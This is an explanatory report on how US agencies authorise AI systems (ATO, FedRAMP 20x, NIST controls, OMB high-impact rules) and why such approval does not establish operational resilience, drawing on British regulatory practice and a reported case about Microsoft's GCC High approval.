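# Assessing the operational resilience of AI systems in government

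## What a government authorisation of an AI system decides

Operational resilience is the ability of a service to keep working, or to recover within a tolerable time, when parts of it fail or come under attack. Government agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence to draft correspondence, search case files and screen applications, so the resilience of public services now depends partly on that of AI systems. Before a US federal agency may operate such a system, a responsible official must authorise it. This approval is usually called an Authority to Operate (ATO).

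An authorisation to operate (ATO) is an official's decision to let an agency run a described information system with a described set of safeguards, and to accept the remaining risk to the agency's work, its assets and the public. Agencies must obtain one under federal information-security law and Circular A-130 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. The method is the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system, and monitor it. Controls are required safeguards, such as tested backups or limits on who can log in, and an assessor checks that they are in place.

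In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency wants an assistant that reads a claimant's letter, looks up the case file and drafts a reply for a caseworker to edit and send. The agency's developers have built the web page, the logs and the search index over the case files. A commercial company owns the language model, which runs in that company's cloud.

### From the boundary to the signature

The team starts by drawing the authorisation boundary, the line around the components that the official will answer for. The web page, the index and the logs fall inside it. The company's cloud falls outside, so the team has to describe what data crosses the boundary, in which direction and on whose authority.

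The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) sets out where an AI model sits in relation to such a boundary. It divides an AI system into a model and an "infrastructure layer", the computing power, storage, network and managed services that host the model. The infrastructure layer needs an ATO, while the model goes through a procedure called Assess Only instead. The team records the model's origin, its training, and the results of vulnerability scans and security tests, then adds this evidence to the infrastructure layer's authorisation package. An organisation can therefore usually add a model to an approved system without a new authorisation. The authorising official makes the final decision on whether one is needed, and DoD expects a new authorisation decision if the change alters the system's risk.

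Next comes categorisation. Under a NIST standard known as FIPS 199, the team asks how much harm would follow if the system lost each of three properties:

- confidentiality, if information reached people who should not have it;
- integrity, if someone improperly changed or destroyed information;
- availability, if users could not get timely and reliable access.

Each answer is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, or high for a severe or catastrophic one. For the benefits assistant, leaking case files or tampering with them would be serious. An outage might rate only low, since caseworkers can write letters themselves for a while. Civilian agencies give the whole system the highest of its three ratings, so the assistant is rated moderate. DoD keeps the three ratings separate, following an instruction written for national security systems. DoD notes that confidentiality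 and integrity are often the primary concerns for AI, but that availability also matters where commanders need timely information. It also recommends that owners review the rating as an AI system's outputs change, and at re-authorisation at the latest.

The rating determines the baseline, a starting list of controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The catalogue groups controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control, AU for audit logs, CP for contingency planning and SI for system and information integrity. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to test something. The organisation may also tailor the list to the system by adding, dropping or adjusting controls. DoD requires system owners to record each deviation in the security plan, where the official can see it, and any unmitigated risk in a "plan of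 action and milestones", a dated list of weaknesses still to be fixed.

An assessor then checks the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms, and reports which ones fall short. Critics dispute how thorough these assessments are in practice. For AI systems, DoD adds a retesting step. When scans of the infrastructure or application produce a high or critical finding, administrators fix the problem and the AI team retests the model in case the fix has affected it. The model's test results also go into the package.

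The package goes to the authorising official, who can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or refuse. DoD reserves conditional authorisation for systems that have not been through every step or have too little supporting evidence. If the team could not repair a serious finding, the official must either refuse authorisation or use the plan of action to justify going ahead. DoD says authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", meaning the quality of the AI's answers, but performance figures should inform their decisions about risk. The guide sets no performance expectations and refers readers to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit.

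After an official signs the authorisation, the system enters continuous monitoring, in which the agency keeps scanning for vulnerabilities, rechecks controls on a schedule and reports changes that might alter the risk. DoD requires a review of security controls at least once a year, and new vulnerability and code scans whenever an organisation adds a model. It wants monitoring to detect deviations from a model's trained behaviour, large volumes of junk data meant to sway outputs, and hostile queries. An official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if the reasons are recorded in a plan of action and an exception to policy. The guide contains no thresholds for acceptable model performance and no standard for how often to check it. DoD expected its Chief Digital and AI Officer and individual system owners to set those.

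### Reusing an assessment of a cloud service

The benefits agency has no practical way to inspect the model company's data centres, and nor do other agencies that want the same service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists so that many agencies can reuse one assessment of a cloud service. The provider assembles a package of evidence, FedRAMP certifies the service, and an agency official reads the package and decides whether the service suits the agency's purpose. In 2022, Congress told agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for that decision. The agency still issues its own authorisation to operate (ATO), because FedRAMP cannot accept risk on the agency's behalf.

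Reuse works through inheritance. A system inherits a control when it is protected by a control that another organisation operates. The benefits assistant, for example, inherits the data centre's guards and backup power. The provider and the agency share responsibility for other controls, such as login, where the provider supplies the mechanism and the agency decides which caseworkers get accounts. The agency alone is responsible for the rest, such as training caseworkers and choosing which files the assistant may search. Systems can also inherit controls from within their own organisation. DoD notes that a model may inherit controls from the infrastructure layer that hosts it.

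An inherited control covers only the services that the provider submitted for certification. A company may sell a dozen products but have only three certified. On 10 November 2026, FedRAMP began listing a description and availability date for each certified service in a provider's package on its Marketplace, the public catalogue of cloud services.

In the military, reuse depends more on how sensitive the information is. DoD treats a FedRAMP authorisation as equivalent to its own Impact Level 2, which covers public information. For non-public information at Impact Level 4, the provider must meet extra controls that DoD calls FedRAMP+. The Defense Information Systems Agency can issue a provisional authorisation, which a unit's own official then uses as the basis for an ATO. DoD calls this sharing of evidence reciprocity. For AI, it has the receiving organisation review the earlier testing and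 authorisation documents against the requirements of the new use.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has begun to change the form of the evidence. Under its established route, Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, providers account for their safeguards control by control, largely in prose. The new route, 20x, relies on Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security outcome that the provider shows to be true, using automated checks as far as possible. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review whether its security training is effective, including training for developers and for the staff who handle incidents and disaster recovery. FedRAMP maps each indicator to the corresponding older controls.

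FedRAMP ran two pilots before it issued permanent rules. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, providers submitted 26 complete packages between May and August 2025, and FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of them in that phase because of unexpected demand and a government shutdown. The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 at the moderate level. FedRAMP opened it only to firms that had passed the first pilot, AI services it had prioritised, and a few critical tools, and received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). The permanent rules, called the Consolidated Rules for 2026, followed in June 2026 and replaced the old impact levels with a new scale of certification classes.

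The table shows the classes beside the levels they replace. The control counts come from the *FedRAMP Controls* guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult and are for the 2023 Rev5 baselines, which FedRAMP has since revised. The right-hand column is based on a count by the reporter Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, published on 3 November 2026.

| Class | Nearest old level | Rev5 controls (2023) | 20x certifications |
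|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (new entry level) | – | 7 full |
| B | Low | 156 | 12 pilot |
| C | Moderate | 323 | 1 full, about 14 pilot |
| D | High | 410 | none |

The one full Class C certification went to Perplexity, which sells an AI search and answer engine. It covers the company's enterprise product and programming interface, and lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use them. OpenAI's ChatGPT already held a pilot certification in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B. Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some of Anthropic's. FedRAMP wrote on its blog that agencies already used the pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacked the data to demonstrate this properly.

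What a provider hands over depends on the class. The entry-level rules show the general pattern. FedRAMP (2026) requires a Class A applicant to supply:

- an overview of the service;
- a record of how it meets each relevant rule and indicator, and how it validated this;
- a real or example copy of the report it will go on publishing once certified.

The applicant supplies the information in machine-readable form where FedRAMP has defined a data format, so that agencies' tools can process it. The package must describe the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days. A Class A applicant must also have passed another recognised assessment in the past year, such as SOC 2 Type II, a commercial audit of a company's security controls. At this level, the applicant can choose whether to have a FedRAMP-recognised assessor check the package before submission.

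### Where continuity enters

Most of the catalogue concerns keeping intruders out and information intact. Continuity of service falls mainly under the contingency-planning family, especially three controls that NIST includes in every baseline (low, moderate and high).

**CP-2 (contingency plan)** requires the organisation to write a plan that identifies the essential functions that depend on the system, sets recovery objectives and restoration priorities, and assigns roles to named people. The plan must explain how those functions will continue through a disruption, compromise or failure, and how the organisation will eventually restore the system in full. Designated officials approve the plan, and the organisation reviews it at intervals it chooses.

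Under **CP-4**, the organisation tests its contingency plan to find out whether it works and whether people are ready to carry it out, then reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. The organisation chooses how often to test and what kind of test to use. NIST's examples range from checklists and tabletop discussions to simulations that fully interrupt the system.

**CP-10 (recovery and reconstitution)** requires the organisation to provide for the system's return to a known state within a set period. That period must be consistent with the recovery time objective, which is how long an outage may last, and the recovery point objective, which is how much recent data may be lost.

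A system rated moderate also needs alternate sites for storage and processing. For a system rated high, the organisation also plans to continue its essential functions with little or no interruption, and tests the plan at the alternate site. For the benefits assistant, a compliant plan might state that caseworkers can wait two days for it to be restored before they go back to writing letters themselves, and that administrators will rebuild the search index from the previous night's backup. The agency sets the two-day limit itself. For the model, the agency relies on the provider's contingency plan, which it inherits.

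Under 20x, indicators cover the same concerns. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Recovery Planning* (2026) calls for the provider to persistently review whether its recovery plans match its recovery objectives, and another calls for the same review of its backups. FedRAMP maps the pair to controls including CP-2, CP-10 and an enhancement of CP-4. Neither is among the seven indicators that a Class A applicant must address. For that class, reporting on the service's availability is recommended but not required.

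DoD's guide for AI has its own lists of priority controls. For a deployed system, it assigns the contingency plan, contingency training and plan testing to the infrastructure layer alone, and system backup (CP-9) to both that layer and the model. It also lists SC-24 (failing in a known state) for the model. The lists omit CP-10, but DoD offers them as a starting point for tailoring, and they do not replace the baseline.

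### Controls written for AI

NIST has been preparing its own adaptation of the catalogue through overlays, which are sets of controls already tailored to a particular kind of system. It plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) aimed to publish the first drafts for comment by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. Progress looks slower. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only a concept paper and the January outline when NIST last updated it, on 20 October 2026. That update changed the project's name, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST describes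 them as a starting point.

NIST's outline covers predictive AI and uses machine maintenance and job applicant screening as its two worked examples. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline, and adds or adjusts controls for risks specific to AI. Its provisional list includes SI-17 (fail-safe procedures) but no contingency-planning controls. An organisation following the outline would still have CP-2, CP-4 and CP-10, because the moderate baseline contains them.

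### A second acceptance of risk

The rules that bind civilian agencies most directly on AI are separate from the ATO. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that a long list of uses are high-impact, including deciding on benefits, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

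Whether the definition covers a system depends largely on the words "principal basis". If the benefits assistant only drafts the wording of a decision that a caseworker has already made, the agency could argue that the definition does not apply. If caseworkers adopt the assistant's assessment of who is eligible, the definition does apply, and having a human in the loop does not by itself exempt the system. In hiring, for example, the government's personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

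For a high-impact use the agency must follow seven practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model can query the service and observe its outputs, or send evaluation data to the vendor and obtain the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, likely effects, costs and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in the development comments on it, and the person accepting the risk signs it.
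3. Monitor performance and adverse effects after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate the AI.
5. Provide human oversight and, with qualifications, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public.

Monitoring under the third practice covers more than a security scan would. OMB wants it designed to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the AI system after deployment, and changes in its data or context of use. OMB also calls for testing and periodic human review "where feasible".

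OMB requires an agency to ensure that the AI has an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". It does not prescribe what the fail-safe should consist of or how to test it. Meeting the requirement does not show that the fail-safe would work in an emergency.

The signature in the second practice accepts the risk of an AI use and is separate from the ATO, which authorises the information system. Under OMB's policy, accepting that risk neither replaces nor overrides the ATO, and agencies must continue to obtain both. OMB encourages agencies to let the person accountable for the results of the work decide whether to accept the risk. At the benefits agency, the head of claims might therefore sign for the assistant's effect on claimants, and a security official might sign for the system that runs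 it.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow the practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the practices still apply where practicable. The officer may also waive a requirement for a particular application if they find in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Without a waiver, an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact AI function that does not meet the practices. OMB also requires a plan for switching off high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level. Each agency decides what that level is and how the work continues while the AI is off.

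## Operational resilience and readiness, and why approval does not establish them

An agency that switches off its AI must still send claimants their letters, and its ability to do so is a matter of operational resilience. Official definitions differ over what has to be resilient. The US Department of Defense, on its engineering site cto.mil, defines operational resilience as the ability of systems to resist, absorb and recover from, or adapt to, an event that might stop them performing their mission. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, defines it as the ability of firms and the financial sector to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions. The British definition fits a public service better, because claimants depend on the agency to deliver the service, whichever systems it uses.

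### Anticipate, withstand, recover, adapt

NIST's guide to the subject, volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160, uses the term "cyber resiliency". Its authors, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, define this as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other trouble affecting systems that depend on computing resources. Each verb is a goal, and the benefits agency from the earlier example could pursue all four:

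- To anticipate is to stay prepared. The agency knows which letters depend on the assistant and has a plan for the day the model provider fails.
- To withstand is to continue essential work during the trouble. Hardship letters still go out, perhaps by hand, while routine ones wait.
- To recover is to restore functions during and after the trouble, in stages if necessary. A key difficulty is how far to trust what comes back: a search index rebuilt from last night's backup may include records that an intruder altered last week.
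- To adapt is to change the work or the technology when the agency can foresee a change in its circumstances, for example before the provider retires a version of the model.

An organisation can withstand an attack without detecting it. Ross and colleagues assume that a skilled attacker will get in and stay, possibly unnoticed, and that the organisation may have to sacrifice less important components to keep its essential work going.

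### Impact tolerance

The four goals carry no numbers. The PRA's method, in force since March 2022, attaches at least one to each service that matters most.

A firm first identifies its important business services. Each delivers something to an identifiable user outside the firm, and the PRA expects a relatively short list. Payroll would not qualify by itself, but the firm must include it in the later steps if an important service depends on it.

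For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable level of disruption. The tolerance always includes a length of time, and the firm must consider adding other measures, such as the volume of transactions interrupted. The firm assumes a disruption has happened and ignores its cause and likelihood. The tolerance must also hold at peak times.

In one of the PRA's examples, a firm holds securities for small and medium-sized asset managers. After six hours of disruption, customers may be unable to settle transactions. After eight, damage to the firm's reputation threatens its soundness. The firm answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for harm to customers and to the PRA for its soundness, so it has two tolerances. It may concentrate on meeting the shorter one if it can show that this also satisfies the PRA.

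A benefits agency would reason mainly from harm to the public. It might decide that no claimant in hardship should wait more than ten working days for a decision, and that even during a disruption no more than one letter in a hundred may state the wrong amount. These limits apply to the letters, while the two-day recovery time objective in the agency's contingency plan applies only to the assistant. Under the PRA's method, a firm chooses these objectives to keep the service within its tolerance.

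Next, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that deliver the service, including anything a supplier provides. It then tests whether the service could stay within tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Relying on a supplier does not excuse a firm for exceeding its tolerance. The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed it, because the board and senior managers must then judge whether that failure is acceptable and explain their reasoning to supervisors.

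The PRA notes that suspending a service can do less harm than running it on data whose integrity the firm cannot assure. A service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance.

### Properties that resemble resilience

The benefits assistant could have any of the following properties while the service around it remained fragile.

- Reliability is the ability to function under stated conditions for a specified period. An assistant that answers 999 requests in every 1,000 through an ordinary year is reliable. The stated conditions do not cover a provider withdrawing the model and, as Ross and colleagues point out, they typically leave out deliberate attackers.
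- Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs or workloads stray from the usual. A robust assistant drafts the right reply to a letter that arrives as a crooked, half-legible scan. The PRA's securities firm invests in more robust systems to stay within its tolerance, so robustness can contribute to resilience, but it is no help once the component has gone.
- Security, as many practitioners use the word, protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. An assistant that has kept every intruder out of the case files is secure in the everyday sense, yet its drafts still stop if the provider goes out of business.
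- Trustworthiness has a broad and a narrow meaning. NIST's engineers use it for the confidence that a system will meet whatever critical requirements apply, and they count resilience among these. Writers on AI often mean that a system is safe, fair, explainable and well documented. An assistant that treats claimants evenly and gives its reasons is trustworthy in the narrow sense, even if the agency could not do without it for a day.
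- Operational readiness is the state in which a system and the organisation using it can perform the intended task under real conditions. The agency is ready on a Monday morning if the search index is current, the logins work and caseworkers know how to correct a bad draft.

An organisation that is ready to use a tool may still be unprepared to work without it. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), an instruction amended in 2019, set three conditions for operational resilience: information resources are trustworthy, missions are ready for those resources to degrade or disappear, and network operations have the means to prevail when something goes wrong. It also called for periodic exercises or evaluations of the ability to operate without any information resources or connectivity. Evidence that the assistant is trustworthy is relevant only to the first condition.

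Some AI auditors make similar distinctions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) separates reliability, security and organisational readiness in its ten top-level categories of risk.

### Shelby's two regulatory logics

In *The AI Resilience Gap* (July 2026), Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford examines the gap between a good system and a durable service. Shelby argues that firms face two sets of rules with different aims. One set concerns whether an AI system is trustworthy in the narrow sense, and includes the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The other concerns whether a service continues when something fails, and includes the PRA's rules and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance. Shelby compares them as follows.

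| | Trustworthy-AI rules | Operational-resilience rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | The model or AI system | The important business service |
| What counts as failure | Harm, bias, opacity, prohibited use | Unavailability, intolerable disruption, failure to recover |
| How they treat suppliers | As sources of documents and subjects of obligations | As dependencies that may be hard to replace and that many firms share |
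| Central question | Can people rely on the system? | Does the service survive if the system proves unreliable? |

A firm could meet every requirement in the first column and still be exposed in the second. Shelby describes an accurate, fair, documented and supervised system that relies on a single outside provider. The system is part of an important service, and the firm has never rehearsed working without it. Shelby thinks the way firms divide the work makes this more likely. Model-risk teams and AI committees handle trustworthiness, while operations managers handle resilience, and the two groups "rarely share a register" of their dependencies. The paper shows that this gap can exist, but not how common it is, because its worked examples are invented and it doesn't count the firms in this position.

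The contrast is less sharp than it appears in the table. Ross and colleagues treat resilience as one aspect of trustworthiness, so a firm that took NIST's broad meaning of the term seriously could not call a system trustworthy while ignoring what happens when it fails. Shelby warns that limits on the length of an outage miss silent degradation, in which a system stays up while its answers get worse. This is true of a tolerance expressed only in hours, but the PRA already tells firms to test for loss of integrity as well as loss of availability. Its statement does not specify how many wrong answers make a service's integrity insufficient, so each firm would have to choose a figure.

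US federal approvals fall partly in both columns. OMB's practices for high-impact AI belong mostly in the first. An ATO also applies to a system, but its contingency-planning controls belong partly in the second column.

Shelby writes about British finance, where regulators can enforce both sets of rules. In *Managing the AI Future*, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) makes a related argument about governments. She describes an "institutional mirage" in which AI appears well governed on paper but depends on staff, infrastructure and connections that fail under stress. Her example is MyAccount, a digital payroll programme that serves more than 800,000 people in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. The region suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. If its government added AI to MyAccount, officials would need to be able to pause or override the AI after a strike had cut the connection.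 This use of AI is hypothetical and the conditions are extreme, but a public body anywhere could depend on a connection whose failure its governance documents don't cover.

### Why approval does not establish resilience

The argument has three premises:

1. An authorisation is a decision about a described system on a given date.
2. Resilience belongs to a service over time, including the staff and suppliers who deliver it.
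3. Staff, suppliers and models change after that date, or lie outside the description.

An official's approval does not establish whether the service would survive a disruption. Two agencies could hold equally valid approvals for the same assistant, even if one has caseworkers who practise writing letters without it every quarter and the other let go of the caseworkers who could do so.

NIST's own wording is good evidence for the first premise. An older version of its authorisation control, reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, describes a management decision to "explicitly accept the risk" on the basis of agreed controls. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, went further in September 2025 when it announced a replacement for its version of the Risk Management Framework. It said the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists, failed to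 account for operational needs, and produced "snapshot in time" assessments. The department had a reason to be harsh about the old method because it was promoting the replacement, but it was also describing its own practice.

The second premise holds whether we use the British definition or treat resilience as a property of systems. Ross and colleagues use "system" for a combination of elements that includes people, procedures and facilities as well as hardware and software. A caseworker who can write letters unaided is part of the system in this sense, even though the authorisation boundary for the benefits assistant leaves caseworkers out.

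The third premise holds more for some agencies than for others. An agency that rents a model from a commercial cloud leaves a great deal outside its boundary. Aqrawi-Whitcomb reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the company advised customers to move their workloads out of its Middle East region. A customer's authorisation papers would have read the same before and after the strikes. An agency that runs an unchanging model on its own servers has less to worry about, but its caseworkers still leave their jobs or forget what they have learned.

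### Contingency plans, monitoring and what an approval promises

The existing approval process already requires contingency plans and tests of those plans. This is a serious objection to the second and third premises, because such plans deal with staff and essential functions as well as software. Ross and colleagues also identify controls in NIST's catalogue that directly support cyber resiliency. An approval is therefore some evidence of resilience.

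The strength of the evidence for resilience depends on how the agency tested its plan for an outage. Suppose it switched the assistant off for three days in its busiest month and caseworkers still kept hardship letters within the ten-day limit. An official who saw that result in the package would have good reason to think the service could survive a similar outage. The official would have much less reason to think so if the agency had only talked through the plan around a table. The official could authorise the system in either case, because NIST lets the organisation choose the type of test, and may even do so before a weakness in the plan has been fixed. Approval alone therefore does not show which test the agency ran or whether the result supports a claim of resilience.

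Monitoring after approval poses a stronger challenge to the first premise. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) allows for ongoing authorisation. In passages that the software company Rise8 reproduces, NIST describes an official who stays informed enough about a system to decide whether its continued operation is acceptable, and contrasts this with re-authorisation, a static decision at a single point in time. Where an agency practises ongoing authorisation, "on a given date" is no longer accurate, and the first premise should refer instead to a series of decisions about a described system.

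The conclusion still follows because agencies usually monitor systems through vulnerability scans and control checks. These can detect an unpatched server, but not that the last caseworker who knew the hardship rules has retired or that the model provider is running out of money. An agency could choose to track such things. The PRA expects firms to update their maps of people and suppliers at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. The Department of War's new method might also narrow the gap, since it includes stress testing before full operation and makes survival in contested conditions one of its principles. The announcement contained no results to show whether it does.

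Another reply is that an authorisation was never a promise of continuity. An official who signs an ATO accepts a risk, which may include a month without the service. Anyone who makes this reply accepts the conclusion and disputes none of the three premises. The collapse of an approved service does not prove that the official did anything wrong, though the argument could be misread as implying it. The fault may lie with a minister or manager who took the approval as a guarantee.

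That defence applies better to the signed approval than to the policy behind it. The Department of Defense instruction made it policy to plan, test and operate information technology so that services were available to authorised users whenever the mission required. When the department later complained that its framework had neglected operational needs, it was judging the process against a similar aim. A civilian agency that rates a system's availability needs as moderate or high has likewise recorded that losing the system would do serious harm, so it can less easily say that continuity was never part of the decision.

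### Three invented cases

A licensing office has a current ATO for a chatbot that books driving tests. The chatbot works well and staff know how to correct its mistakes, so the service is ready for an ordinary day. However, the office has closed its telephone line and has no fallback, meaning a prepared way to work without the AI. If the public can wait a week to book and the provider restores the chatbot within a day, the office stays within its impact tolerance despite the outage. But if the provider were lost permanently and finding another took three months, the office would exceed its tolerance. Because that scenario is severe but plausible, the service is not resilient, even though it is approved.

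A benefits office is testing a drafting assistant that nobody has authorised. The usual number of caseworkers still write and send every letter, and they look at the assistant's drafts only afterwards, for comparison. The service is resilient to losing the assistant, because claimants would notice no difference. The assistant itself may still not be ready for use, and the service's resilience does not excuse the missing approval. If the assistant reads real case files, an intruder might reach them through it, and full staffing cannot undo a leak. The office knows little about its resilience to that kind of disruption.

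Suppose a tax authority has an approved system that tells callers whether they qualify for a rebate. The system has been available every minute of the past year, but one in six of its answers is wrong. If the authority's tolerance covers only outages, it would record no breach. If it had also set a limit of one wrong answer in fifty, the service would be far outside its tolerance, and suspending it might do callers less harm than keeping it on. Whether this is a failure of readiness or resilience depends on when the errors began, which the approval does not show. If the error rate has been this high since the first day, the system was never ready for the task. If the system was accurate until the provider changed the model in March, the authority had a working service and failed to notice or contain a disruption, which is a failure of resilience.

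## How much evidence stands behind an approval

A weakness can affect the decision to approve a system only if someone has looked for it and reported it. The official who approved the invented tax authority's system, for example, could have known about its wrong answers only if someone had measured them. The fullest public account of an approval granted on thin evidence concerns a cloud service rather than an AI system.

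### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive government data. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), written for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes how it was approved through the FedRAMP programme. The case is relevant because AI services reach agencies through the same programme. The article names no AI tool that runs on GCC High, so its findings do not show that any particular government AI system was unsafe.

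The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor and the department's own staff had reviewed it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where encryption protects it. Microsoft replied that drawing them for every service was too challenging. The reviewers then asked for a diagram of just one service, the email platform Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't specify where along the route data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers supplied a template, but never received a diagram they thought detailed enough.

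Microsoft's main contact with the programme, John Bergin, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard to draw to. The company says it found other ways to share the information. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map its products, which rest on decades-old code. If they are right, the company may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to supply the detail.

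In summer 2023 the White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing because Chinese state hackers had stolen officials' emails from GCC, a Microsoft cloud that FedRAMP had authorised. That October, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High, a more expensive Microsoft cloud, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. He told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. At a meeting in December, Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had authorised GCC High, took Microsoft's side and criticised FedRAMP's work.

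Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in summer 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence from Microsoft. It finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found "issues that are fundamental" to risk management, including how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never passed this feedback on.

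FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and that an authorisation with conditions was "better value". In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, noted unknown risks and urged agencies to read the package carefully.

The decision has a reasonable defence. Agencies would probably have kept using GCC High after a refusal, whereas approving it with conditions gave FedRAMP some leverage over Microsoft, which says it has met them. The Justice Department also thought the product was better than its old data centres. But under this argument the agencies' dependence on one supplier became a reason for approval, although an assessor of operational resilience would have counted it as a weakness.

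The missing diagrams mattered mostly for confidentiality. A complete set might have helped the Justice Department see which services would fail together, but it would not have shown whether the department could work for a week without email.

The package also left out Microsoft's use of foreign engineers, which nobody had asked about. In 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft used engineers in China to service sensitive government systems, including GCC High, although the department barred non-US citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft concedes the omission from the security plan it gave the department, but says it told officials about the engineers before 2020. It has since ended the practice. ProPublica found the same omission in a plan that Microsoft gave the Defense Department in 2025.

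The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, told Dudley and Burke that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. The attached report succeeded by that standard, because it told agencies how little FedRAMP knew. But it helps only agencies that can follow it up, and Dudley and Burke report that many have too few staff to do so. The report is also hard to reconcile with the White House's 2024 memorandum on the programme, which said FedRAMP must be capable of rigorous reviews.

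### Who pays the assessor

FedRAMP relies on outside firms to check a provider's claims, and the provider hires and pays them. Microsoft used two for GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told Dudley and Burke that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product.

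Kratos "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would sign off on something it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to comment. The claim about what the firms said in private therefore rests on one unnamed person, while the account of the approval is based on minutes, emails and an internal summary that ProPublica obtained.

FedRAMP's own conduct is better evidence of a conflict of interest. It encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticisms they did not want to raise with their clients or put in official reports, which it would have had little reason to do if it trusted those reports. People who had worked with FedRAMP said that this practice exposed real problems but also undermined the purpose of having independent assessors. GSA denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict for auditors who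 meet professional standards, and says that assessors should record any problems they find as formal findings.

FedRAMP eventually put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some assessors more training. Bergin argued instead that because FedRAMP chooses which firms may assess, it should either accept their answers or take its complaint to them. That is a fair point about who should have acted, but settling it would not give an agency that relies on the assessment any more information.

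*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents these findings as a warning for agencies now adopting AI, whose suppliers go through the same programme.

### A new model inside an approved service

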